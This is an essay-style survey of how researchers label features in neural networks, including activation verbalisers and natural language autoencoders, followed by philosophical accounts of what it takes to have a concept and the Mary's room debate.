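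Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in about 80% of the lists of top sentences, whether the list came from a neuron or from a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of neurons that nobody had any reason to treat as a unit. They agreed on a pattern in only 14% of lists of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore alike. Searching more widely helps, but even a large body of text may not contain what activates a feature most. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a way of generating texts to activate a chosen direction, and reports that for 31% of 512 features the best generated text produced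 a stronger activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million words and word fragments.

Even an accurate label may describe nothing that the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomised models, then had another language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and test the labels. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the randomised models as for the originals, especially when the models were larger. Scores dropped to about chance in a control where the network received new random noise in place of each word every time the word occurred.

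A random network still passes along information about the current word, so a feature that responds to a single word can get a good label. But Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. The label scores don't reflect this difference because they measure only whether a description matches a pattern of activation.

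Labelling a neuron from its top examples can also miss the concepts whose absence it encodes. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem in image classifiers. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters might respond to a setter's snout and feet while the snouts of other breeds suppress it. Its top images would all show setters, so nobody could tell from them that other breeds' snouts suppress the neuron.

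To find out how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a network's final layer and pasted a small patch into a corner. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one, but it fell to 0.03 with patches chosen because they activated the unit least. The drop was similarly large in an older network and smaller in a newer type of network.

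They also trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it. A standard correction stopped the classifier from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When the researchers put patches beside the malignant lesions instead, it recognised only 17% of them. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%. The records of the hospital's 40 patients might similarly all lack something, such as a follow-up appointment, and the interpreter could compare them for a long time without noticing.

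A description of what activates a feature also leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested labels by steering, which means strengthening a feature and observing the output. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature often failed to capture its effect. Labels based on the words the feature made more likely captured it better, and combining the two kinds worked best overall.

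### Models that put activations into words

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained language models to describe activations directly, so that nobody has to collect and read examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into the prompt of another and trains the second model to answer questions about them. It uses training questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after, and then tests the model on information that the input text does not contain. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to sparse autoencoders, giving the model a single feature's direction and having it complete the phrase "The target concept is".

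Training on known answers leaves open how well these models do when nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for answers. Their method uses two language models. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of English, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the English alone. Training the two together reduces the error

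$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The text has the same role as the list of active features in a sparse autoencoder. This setup doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of the passage leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

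Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. This barely affected the reconstructions, so the two models were probably not communicating through a code hidden in the wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a stricter check, giving the text to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. While Claude was completing a couplet, the verbaliser's description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and pushed Claude's activations in the direction of the difference. Claude changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

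The descriptions also contained many false statements about the text Claude was reading, and training did not reduce them. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage never mentioned. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that the confidence figures written by four oracles gave no useful signal of whether their answers were correct, although agreement among twenty sampled answers did.

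Models that describe activations in words, called verbalisers, may only be guessing at the input text and describing that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that two earlier methods did no better than a model with no access to the activations. But *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case that guessing at the text can't explain. The researchers gave the same text to versions of one model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word, and the verbaliser produced a different answer for each version.

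In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work out an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. A stronger model did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the information, but the verbaliser had put into words something that Qwen could not report. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false statements in the descriptions by rewarding true ones briefly at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training kept improving the reconstructions but made the descriptions worse at some of the tasks they were meant for.

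This last result fits Šekrst and Geld's (2026) argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it explains it. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how a model might get from Dallas to the state's capital. A description might also read "fires on words like 'sorry', and is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second half could be false without affecting the score.

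This objection applies to the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated descriptions as hypotheses and confirmed their case studies by other methods. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that independent confirmation is hardest to get where people most want it, such as on whether a model believes it is being tested. The verbaliser mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the evaluations more realistic. But a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern.

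### Whether more evidence would settle the matter

Many labelling errors come from looking at too few inputs, and more data would correct them. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no amount of data would settle some choices between descriptions. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist trying to translate a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". She tries the word on other occasions, and the speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there isn't. "Rabbit" fits this evidence, but so do "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever one is present, the others are too.

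The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one. But she has to translate the speaker's word for "same", and if she translates it as "belongs with" instead, the answers will fit "rabbit part" as well as they fitted "rabbit". Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He thought that even the complete physical truth about the speakers would leave the choice between manuals open, because there is no further fact for a manual to be right about.

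An interpreter faces a similar choice when several labels fit the same activations. Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. In practice, the interpreter can rule out many of the rival labels by testing prompts that mention other cities, such as San Antonio and Atlanta. She can also intervene on the model, as Anthropic researchers did when they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", but when they replaced the features they had labelled "Texas" with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". One would expect this result if the original features stood for Texas, but not if they stood for a group of southern cities.

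Interventions can also provide evidence against a label that seemed to fit. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence in such tests that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied. Researchers may also be able to distinguish between the rival accounts of evaluation awareness, for instance by using prompts that look artificial but obviously aren't tests.

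But some rival labels imply the same result for every intervention. In the hospital example, the model receives only records, so no edit to a record or an activation will favour "patients with failing kidneys" over "records that report failing kidneys", or the reverse. The labels still differ in what they imply about the healthy patient with a mistyped laboratory value. Under the first, the feature has misrepresented the patient, while under the second it has correctly represented the record. Harding's appeal to the model's task favours the first label, since the hospital trained the model to predict which people would fall ill. That seems a good reason, but it comes from what people wanted the model for, and no further measurement of the network would have supplied it. So something of Quine's problem remains for anyone who wants to know when the model is mistaken, though it doesn't affect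 predictions of the model's output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a different difficulty: nobody, they argue, can interpret a network without bringing in assumptions, a problem philosophers of science call theory-ladenness. An interpreter who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once, though she may think she has assumed nothing. If her version keeps only the largest activations, she has also assumed that a feature is rarely important when it is weakly active. The best explanation for her also depends on which concepts she already has and what she wants to do, since a rough label might be enough for steering a model but far too rough for guaranteeing that it is safe.

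There can still be a right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network has one ideal explanation, and that people can judge their own explanations against it. People can also discover that an assumption behind their labels is wrong. For example, labelling a feature from its top examples assumes that a strong activation means something is present. Hesse and colleagues also looked at the weakest activations and showed where that assumption fails.

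The assumption that existing words will be adequate is harder to test. A labeller, whether a person or a language model, describes features in a language that people already speak. OpenAI noted that some neurons might represent concepts that humans don't understand or have words for. A label for such a neuron would score badly, but so would a label for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and we can't tell the two apart from the score. The hospital's interpreter could add conditions and exceptions to "elderly kidney patients" until the description fitted all 40 records and no others, but she might still not know why anyone would group those patients together.

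## What it takes to have a concept

An interpreter might find a description that fits all 40 of the hospital's records. Whether it would give them the model's concept depends on what having a concept involves, and philosophers disagree even about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views. The first is that a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in the mind that recurs in many thoughts. The second is that it is an ability, such as being able to tell cats from other animals and draw conclusions about cats. The third is that it is a meaning, an abstract object that many people can grasp.

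Three people at the hospital are useful test cases. A clerk has memorised the names of the 40 patients. A nurse runs the model on every new record and checks whether the feature fires. A doctor has studied so many records that she can pick out new patients of this kind about as well as the model does, but she can't explain how. Most people would probably agree that the clerk lacks the concept, but the nurse and the doctor are harder to judge.

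### Sorting cases correctly

On the simplest account, someone has a concept if they can tell the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. In *Having Concepts* (2004), the philosopher Jerry Fodor observes that cognitive psychologists routinely assume this. The interpreter would then have the clear task of studying records until she can sort new ones. The clerk fails this test when patient 1,001 arrives. The doctor passes, and the nurse passes only while he has the model.

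But sorting can require very little. The philosopher Robert Brandom notes that a parrot could learn to say "That's red" whenever it saw something red, and that thermostats and land mines also respond reliably to their surroundings. Software that alerted a doctor whenever the feature fired would sort patients exactly as the model does, but it would be odd to say the software had a concept of their condition.

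Sorting also leaves open which concept a person is using. If all dogs barked and nothing else did, someone could sort dogs from other things perfectly with a concept of barkers and no concept of dogs. Asking them about a hypothetical silent dog would reveal this. But no test case can distinguish the concept of a triangle from the concept of a closed figure with three sides, because nothing could be one without being the other. Fodor concludes that only sorting things as triangles shows that someone has the concept of a triangle, which is circular as an account of what it takes to have that concept.

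Conversely, a person may have a concept but sort badly with it. Suppose the doctor can recognise the model's patients and can recognise pregnancy from a record, but pregnancy shifts the laboratory values she unknowingly relies on. She can't pick out the model's patients who are pregnant, but she can think about them and wonder how to treat them. Fodor uses a similar case to argue that concepts can't be sorting abilities, because sorting abilities don't combine freely as concepts do. Christopher Peacocke, one of the philosophers he criticises, replies that concepts combine through what they refer to. On his view, the doctor can know what it would be for a patient to belong to both groups without being able to tell who does.

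Psychologists have found that people often sort things by how closely they resemble typical examples. This may be why people are quicker to say that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. An interpreter who reads the records on which the feature fires most strongly would probably learn to sort this way. But when people stop to think, they often overrule resemblance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people, including children, say that a dog is still a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. Similarly, treatment might bring all of a patient's laboratory values back to normal without removing the underlying condition. Someone who sorts by resemblance would leave that patient out, and so might the model.

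### Different concepts of the same patients

The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which is how it presents that thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but being told that Orwell is Blair can teach someone something, unlike being told that Orwell is Orwell. Peacocke turns this into a test, on which two concepts are distinct if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one.

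Suppose the model picks out all and only the patients with a particular inherited enzyme defect. A geneticist thinks of them as people with the defect, and the doctor thinks of them as people whose records have a certain look. Both would learn something if they found out they had been thinking about the same patients. By Peacocke's test they have different concepts, even if they agree on every case.

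This makes "having the model's concept" ambiguous. If it only means referring to the same patients, the geneticist already has it, even though the records the model reads never mention enzymes. If it also means thinking of the patients as the model does, the interpreter needs to know what in a network could correspond to a sense. The best candidate is probably the feature's role, meaning which parts of a record make it fire and what the network then does. An interpreter with functional understanding could describe that role in detail and still not think of patients as the model does, just as a historian can explain how medieval doctors grouped patients by their humours without ever thinking of a patient that way herself.

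### Drawing the right inferences

On inferential role theories, having a concept means being disposed to draw certain inferences with it. This would explain what Brandom's parrot lacks, since the parrot doesn't take anything to follow from "That's red", such as that the thing has a colour. Peacocke's standard example is the concept of conjunction, which the word "and" expresses. Someone has it if they find these three forms of inference compelling without needing a further reason, and find them compelling because of their form:

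$$\frac{p \text{ and } q}{p} \qquad \frac{p \text{ and } q}{q} \qquad \frac{p \quad\; q}{p \text{ and } q}$$

The first two let a thinker infer either part of a conjunction from the whole, and the last lets them infer the conjunction from its parts.

The hospital model has counterparts of both kinds of inference. Certain combinations of diagnoses and laboratory values make the feature fire, and when it fires, the predicted risk changes. An interpreter with a complete table of these connections would know which inferences to draw, but on Peacocke's account she would not have the concept unless she also found them compelling herself. As long as she consults the table and reports what the model would conclude, she is in the historian's position, with functional understanding but not grasp. With enough practice she might stop needing the table, which suggests a way to close that gap.

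The doctor is already partway to having the concept. She concludes that a patient needs watching because the patient belongs to the group, but she can't say what in the record led her to place the patient there. The nurse can draw the same conclusion, but his only ground for it is the model's output.

Fodor's main objection is that nobody can say which inferences count toward having a concept. If all of them do, any two people who disagree about trees have different concepts of a tree, and practically nobody shares a concept with anybody else. If only some do, the theory needs a principled way to separate inferences that belong to the concept from those that only express beliefs about the things it applies to. Fodor, following Quine, thinks there isn't one. The same problem arises for the hospital's model. If engineers retrained it on new data and the same feature then raised the predicted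 risk of stroke slightly less, it would be hard to say whether the model's concept had changed or only its beliefs about those patients.

He also thinks the account is circular. Nobody could learn the concept of conjunction from the rule that "p and q" is true if and only if p and q are both true, because understanding that rule already requires the concept. Similarly, an interpreter who learns a concept entirely from a definition might get only what she could have built from concepts she already had. This may be less of a problem when she learns by practice, which can change how a person sorts things and draws inferences without their stating any rule.

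### Having a mental symbol for the property

Fodor holds that having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as such. Someone who thinks about her grandmother's favourite animals, which happen to be dogs, isn't necessarily thinking about them as dogs. On Fodor's view, a thought is about dogs because it uses a mental symbol with the right connection to them. Horsey (2006) describes this position, informational atomism, as the claims that lawlike relations between mind and world fix what a concept is about and that the concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure. Knowing particular facts about dogs isn't part of having the concept, so two people can share it while believing very different things about dogs.

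The interpreter would then need a symbol in her mind that responds reliably to patients of this kind because they are of this kind. How it comes to respond wouldn't matter. The response could depend on a trained eye, as the doctor's does, or perhaps on an instrument, in which case even the nurse might have the concept.

The nurse, though, may just be thinking of "patients the model flags", which is like thinking of dogs as one's grandmother's favourite animals. That description and the concept of the condition apply to different patients when the model makes a mistake. The model flags the healthy patient with the mistyped laboratory value, but she doesn't have the condition. The nurse has the concept of the condition only if he can make sense of the model being wrong. Fodor's account allows for this difference but gives the interpreter no way to check which thought she is having. Horsey accepts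 much of the account but argues that it needs some rules of inference after all.

### Deferring to other people

The philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that a person can have a concept they partly misunderstand. His main example is a man who has had arthritis for years. The man knows that arthritis is painful, that stiffening joints are a symptom and that it is better than liver cancer. He also tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

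Burge then imagines a community in which people use the word "arthritis" more broadly, so that it covers the ailment in the thigh. In that community, the man has the same body, pains and history up to the conversation, and he makes the same remark, but the remark is correct because "arthritis" means something else there. He has never had a thought about arthritis, because nobody around him has given him a word for it. Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on their social environment. Someone who knew everything about the man's brain, but nothing about how other people use the word, couldn't tell which concept he had.

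Critics reply that in both cases the man has his own, broader concept that applies to thighs. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* finds Burge's answer unconvincing and argues instead that no alternative concept matches the man's understanding, because he thinks he understands the word only partially. This seems right about the conversation with the doctor. If the man had meant something broader all along, he would have had no reason to back down.

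Burge's account requires much less of a person than the others do. A patient who hears the doctor use a new name for the condition, and uses it as she does, could think about the condition without being able to recognise a single case. But at present no group of people has a word for the model's patients, and it is harder to say whether a person could defer to the model itself. Besides deference to experts, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* mentions contact with instances and theorising about them as ways to come to think about a kind of thing, and the interpreter has 40 instances to work with.

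Still, an interpreter who could only defer would lack most of what people want from one. The man in Burge's example has the concept of arthritis but grasps it weakly, and he relies on someone else to tell him when he is wrong.

### Using a concept in new thoughts

In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a requirement that very different kinds of theories can accept. Someone who can think that $a$ is $F$ must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$, for every property $G$ they have a conception of, and that $b$ is $F$, for other things $b$. For example, anyone who can think that Ann is ill and that Bob is tall can also think that Bob is ill. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) includes a similar idea by defining concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought.

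How much the constraint rules out depends on how strictly one reads it. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, note that Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that human thought may only approximate the ideal. Requiring a person to be capable of thinking all other combinations might exclude ordinary people, but requiring only one new combination would make the constraint nearly trivial. *The Generality of Particular Thought* also rejects the strong version and defends a weaker one.

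Suppose that the doctor's skill consists only of a feeling she gets while reading a record. If she can't also wonder whether the condition runs in families, or imagine that a patient she has never met has it, then even on a moderate reading of the constraint she has a knack for sorting but no concept to go with it. The nurse can think all these things, but his concept may still be just that of a patient the model flags. Even the clerk can ask whether the people on his list have anything in common. So meeting the constraint helps to show that someone has a concept, but not that the concept is the model's.

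### Whether AI systems have concepts

This assumes that the model has a concept for the interpreter to acquire. Calling its way of sorting patients a machine concept leaves open whether it is anything like a human one. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models have something that works much like a human concept. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it by what is connected.

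Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Another feature responds to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Many philosophers would add that one must be able to misapply a concept. Beckmann and Queloz think training can meet this requirement, because it selects internal states for what they do and so gives them a function they can fail to perform.

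State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and in some cases tracks facts as they change. The main evidence comes from the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. It still made legal moves in games that began with an opening left out of its training data. Researchers using simple probes at first failed to find the colours of the pieces in its activations. They succeeded when they looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". A black piece is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so the network represents the board in a way closer to a player's description than a spectator's.

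Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz rely on a network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which first memorised answers and later replaced them with a procedure that works for every sum. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the procedure because it needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that language models understand things as people do. A model usually runs many mechanisms at once for a single task. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model combines a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of its final digits. Some mechanisms are much worse than others. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the premises sound can override it, so models are more likely to reject a valid argument if it involves an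 absurd claim, such as that apples are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. People also use shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice them and overrule them in favour of a simpler, more general explanation.

Sceptics explain the successes of language models differently, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) sets out their case. The crudest version, that models repeat text they have memorised, is wrong because models demonstrably produce text that isn't in their training data. A better version is that models succeed only on problems similar enough to their training examples. Sceptics cite cases where rewording a problem makes a model's performance collapse, which they think wouldn't happen to someone who had the relevant concept.

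Millière and Buckner reply that success and failure are both imperfect evidence of what a system can do, since a model may succeed through a shortcut or fail for some unrelated reason. They recommend combining controlled experiments with interventions on the model's internals. Research on grammar provides examples of both. Models trained only on text in which the verb comes right after its subject can still make the two agree when many words separate them. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, it became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring that a model can only predict words because its initial training rewarded it for predicting words.

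A talk abstract, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what people mean by "concept" that earlier research overlooked. If so, a model could pass tests designed to detect concepts in children or animals and still lack concepts. But the patterns might equally come from a mind that has concepts and combines them in unfamiliar ways.

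Some of this disagreement is about what the question means. *Machine understanding* (2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and asks researchers to specify the relation, the system and the target. A large language model may well have something like the concept of a bridge, at least on accounts based on sorting, inference or causal connection. The case for the hospital model is weaker. It sorts patients and uses the result to predict their risk, but nothing in the example suggests that it could represent the condition as hereditary, or suppose that a healthy patient had it. If it couldn't, it would fail all but the weakest versions of the generality constraint. On Shea's definition, it would also need deliberate conscious thought. An interpreter who learned to recognise the model's patients and reason about them might therefore have a fuller concept than the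 model did.

### Marks of grasp

No single test settles whether a person has grasped a machine concept, but the accounts suggest some marks to look for. A person who has a good grasp of one can do most of these things:

- apply it to new cases without consulting the system, including cases unlike the examples they learned from
- reason with it, both from evidence to the concept and from the concept to what follows
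- combine it with their other concepts to ask questions, deny things and suppose things
- recognise that they or the system have misapplied it
- tell it apart from other concepts that cover the same known cases, such as "people on the list" or "patients the model flags"

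## Phenomenal concepts, physical concepts and Mary's room

People often lack a concept because nobody has explained it to them. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether there are concepts that no explanation, however complete, could supply. Their examples come from conscious experience, and most of these philosophers mainly want to know whether physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, minds included, is true.

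### Jackson's argument about Mary

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Frank Jackson (1982) describes a man called Fred who can see a colour that nobody else can. Fred sorts a heap of ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if someone mixes them up while he isn't looking, he can sort them the same way again. The groups look as different to him as yellow and blue do, so he has two words where other people have only "red". He has tried to teach his friends the difference and failed. Jackson argues that scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour and still not know what his extra colour is like. He adds that if surgeons found a way to give other people a visual system like Fred's, people would be enormously interested, because they would expect to find out at last what the colour is like.

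Jackson makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal facts that follow from them. Jackson counts functional roles as physical, so Mary's physical and functional understanding of colour vision is complete. Jackson thinks it is obvious that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.

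In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. Before she leaves, there is something about other people that she doesn't know, since she learns it on leaving.
3. Therefore, some truths about other people are missing from the physical account.

The first premise is part of the story, so the argument depends on the second. Jackson mentions other people because any physicalist can agree that Mary learns about her own experience of red, which didn't exist until she saw the tomato. He claims that other people's experiences had a feature all along that she knew nothing about. He also thinks she wasn't just slow to draw conclusions, since she won't say when she sees the tomato that she could have worked this out with a little more logic. Jackson adds that it doesn't matter whether she could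 have imagined red, because if physicalism were true, she would already have known what seeing red was like and wouldn't have needed to imagine it.

The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism as well. Dualists believe that experiences have non-physical properties. If a dualist lectured Mary about these properties on her black-and-white television, she would still learn something when she left the room. Jackson replies that lectures could tell her everything physical but not everything about non-physical properties. This assumes that a good enough lecture could teach Mary all there is to know about any physical property. Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something but reject this assumption.

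### Nagel's bat and the objective description of experience

Thomas Nagel (1974) had already raised a similar problem in *What is it like to be a bat?* He proposes that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. Scientists can study how this works. But if someone imagines having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, they learn at most what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

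Jackson took Nagel to be saying that people can't extrapolate from their own experiences to a bat's. He thought this was no threat to physicalism, which isn't a view about what people can imagine. But Nagel explains in a footnote that his point is about what it takes to have a concept, not about what we can know. He thinks that people can't even conceive of a bat's experience unless they can adopt its point of view, at least roughly. A point of view in this sense belongs to a type of creature, so people can usually take up one another's. Taking up a point of view can also be a matter of degree. Nagel suggests that blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane may be able to get somewhat closer to the bat's.

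Nagel contrasts experience with lightning. A Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon, but could never understand the human concept of lightning, which is tied to how it looks. Science often advances by leaving the human point of view behind. This works for lightning because there is more to lightning than its appearance. But he argues that when we try to understand an experience, leaving behind the subject's point of view takes us further from the experience itself.

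Nagel doesn't conclude that physicalism is false. He compares us to an early Greek philosopher who hears that matter is energy. The statement is true, but the philosopher has no idea how it could be.

Nagel ends by proposing what he calls an objective phenomenology, which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that creatures who could never have them would understand. It might begin with trying to explain to someone blind from birth what it is like to see. Nagel thinks that comparing red to the sound of a trumpet is little use, but that the structure of perception might be easier to convey. Jackson's reply to Churchland happens to contain an example. A black-and-white lecture could tell Mary that the experience of yellow differs from that of blue nearly as much as white differs from black. She would then know something about what the two experiences are like without having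 had either.

Tümkaya (2021) reads the proposal as an attempt to make physicalism intelligible. Nagel always expected such a description to leave something out, but thought it could achieve a good deal. In a later note, *Objective bat phenomenology*, he denies having said that we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat, and says that research on bats' experiences has produced just the kind of results he had in mind.

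### Physicalist replies that do without a new concept

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary learns no new fact when she leaves the room. Instead, she gains the abilities to imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight. Similarly, someone who has read every book on cycling still has to learn to ride a bicycle, but this doesn't show that the books omitted a fact. On this view, no lecture could have given Mary what she lacked because lectures don't confer abilities of this kind.

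Jackson replies by supposing that Mary once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. On seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from her own case. Jackson argues that she can't be wondering about her abilities, which stay the same throughout, so she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about other people. A defender of Lewis might answer that Mary is wondering whether other people have the experience she can now imagine, which isn't obviously a fact that was missing from her books.

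Brian Loar raised a harder problem. Someone who has tasted a coconut can think that coconuts have this taste, and perhaps that thought only expresses an ability to recognise the taste. But they can also think that if coconuts did not have this taste, fewer people would buy them. It is hard to see how an ability to recognise the taste could be part of what they are supposing. Mary can do the same with red. She can deny that a cucumber looks like that, or wonder whether dogs ever see anything like that. Someone who can think so many different things about how red looks has more than an ability to recognise it, and by the standards of the generality constraint she seems to have a concept of it.

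Some physicalists, known as analytic functionalists, think Mary learned nothing that she could not have worked out. In their view, a word like "pain" means a state with certain typical causes and effects, such as injury and crying out, and Mary already knew all the causes and effects of seeing red. But people apply such concepts to themselves without checking any causes or effects. Balog (2009) argues in *Phenomenal Concepts* that the concepts therefore can't be defined by causes and effects.

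Jackson himself gave up the knowledge argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he observes that purely physical causes take Mary from not knowing what red is like to knowing. He thinks our opinions about our experiences shouldn't go beyond what the best explanation of those opinions requires, and that the best explanation here is physical. He now holds that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information.

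He also tries to explain why it seems otherwise. Facts about relations and functions usually take work to collect. Finding out whether Chicago's weather is typical for the time of year, for example, takes many observations. But the senses deliver such facts quickly and easily, so the facts seem to be about a simple intrinsic quality. Mary therefore mistakes physical information, acquired in an unusual way, for information about something more than the physical. This may explain why Mary would overrate her discovery, but it does less to show how she could have made the deduction in her room, which Jackson had originally found so hard to believe.

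### A new concept of a property Mary already knew

In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, David Papineau gives a reply that he says most physicalists now favour in some form. In her room, Mary could already think about the experience of seeing red, but only under a physical concept, for instance as a certain pattern of activity in the visual system. When she sees the tomato, she gains a phenomenal concept of the same experience, a concept of it as it feels to the person who has it. She can now think

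$$\text{seeing red} = \text{THAT experience}$$

with her old concept on the left and her new one on the right. The thought is new to her in the way that "Orwell is Blair" may be new to someone who knows both names. It doesn't follow that there are two experiences, any more than that there were two men.

Philosophers call this the phenomenal concept strategy. Sundström (2011), in *Phenomenal concepts*, compares Mary to someone who sees two things but doesn't know that their number is the square root of four, because she lacks the concept of a square root. The comparison shows how a person can know a fact under one concept and not under another. But a teacher could explain square roots to that person, and physicalists need to say why no teacher could give Mary the concept she lacks.

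Sundström finds two ideas in most versions of the strategy. The first is that phenomenal concepts are inferentially isolated from physical ones, meaning no one could infer a phenomenal description from a physical description, however long. The second is that they are experience-dependent, meaning a person must have had an experience to have a phenomenal concept of it. Together these would explain why Mary can't work out what seeing red is like by reasoning but learns it when she sees a tomato.

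Papineau also explains why dualism is tempting. When someone thinks about pain under a phenomenal concept, they normally have a pain or imagine one, so the thought itself feels a little like pain. When they think about the activity of certain neurons, nothing hurts. They conclude that the second thought leaves out the pain, and in one sense it does, since it doesn't produce any. But it may still be about pain, just as a thought about measles is about measles without giving anyone the disease.

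### Why a description would not supply the concept

Physicalists disagree about what makes phenomenal concepts special, and so about what Mary was missing. Loar, whose *Phenomenal States* (1990) began much of this discussion, thought they were recognitional concepts. His example is a person who comes across an unfamiliar succulent in the California desert and can soon recognise others of the kind without having a name for it. Mary's concept of red experience would be a similar ability directed at her own mind. It would pick out the experience directly, without relying on a description.

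From her books, Mary could derive a reliable test for whether someone is seeing red, but using a test is different from recognising something. She would be like a visitor to the desert who can identify the succulent with a botanical key but never finds any plant familiar.

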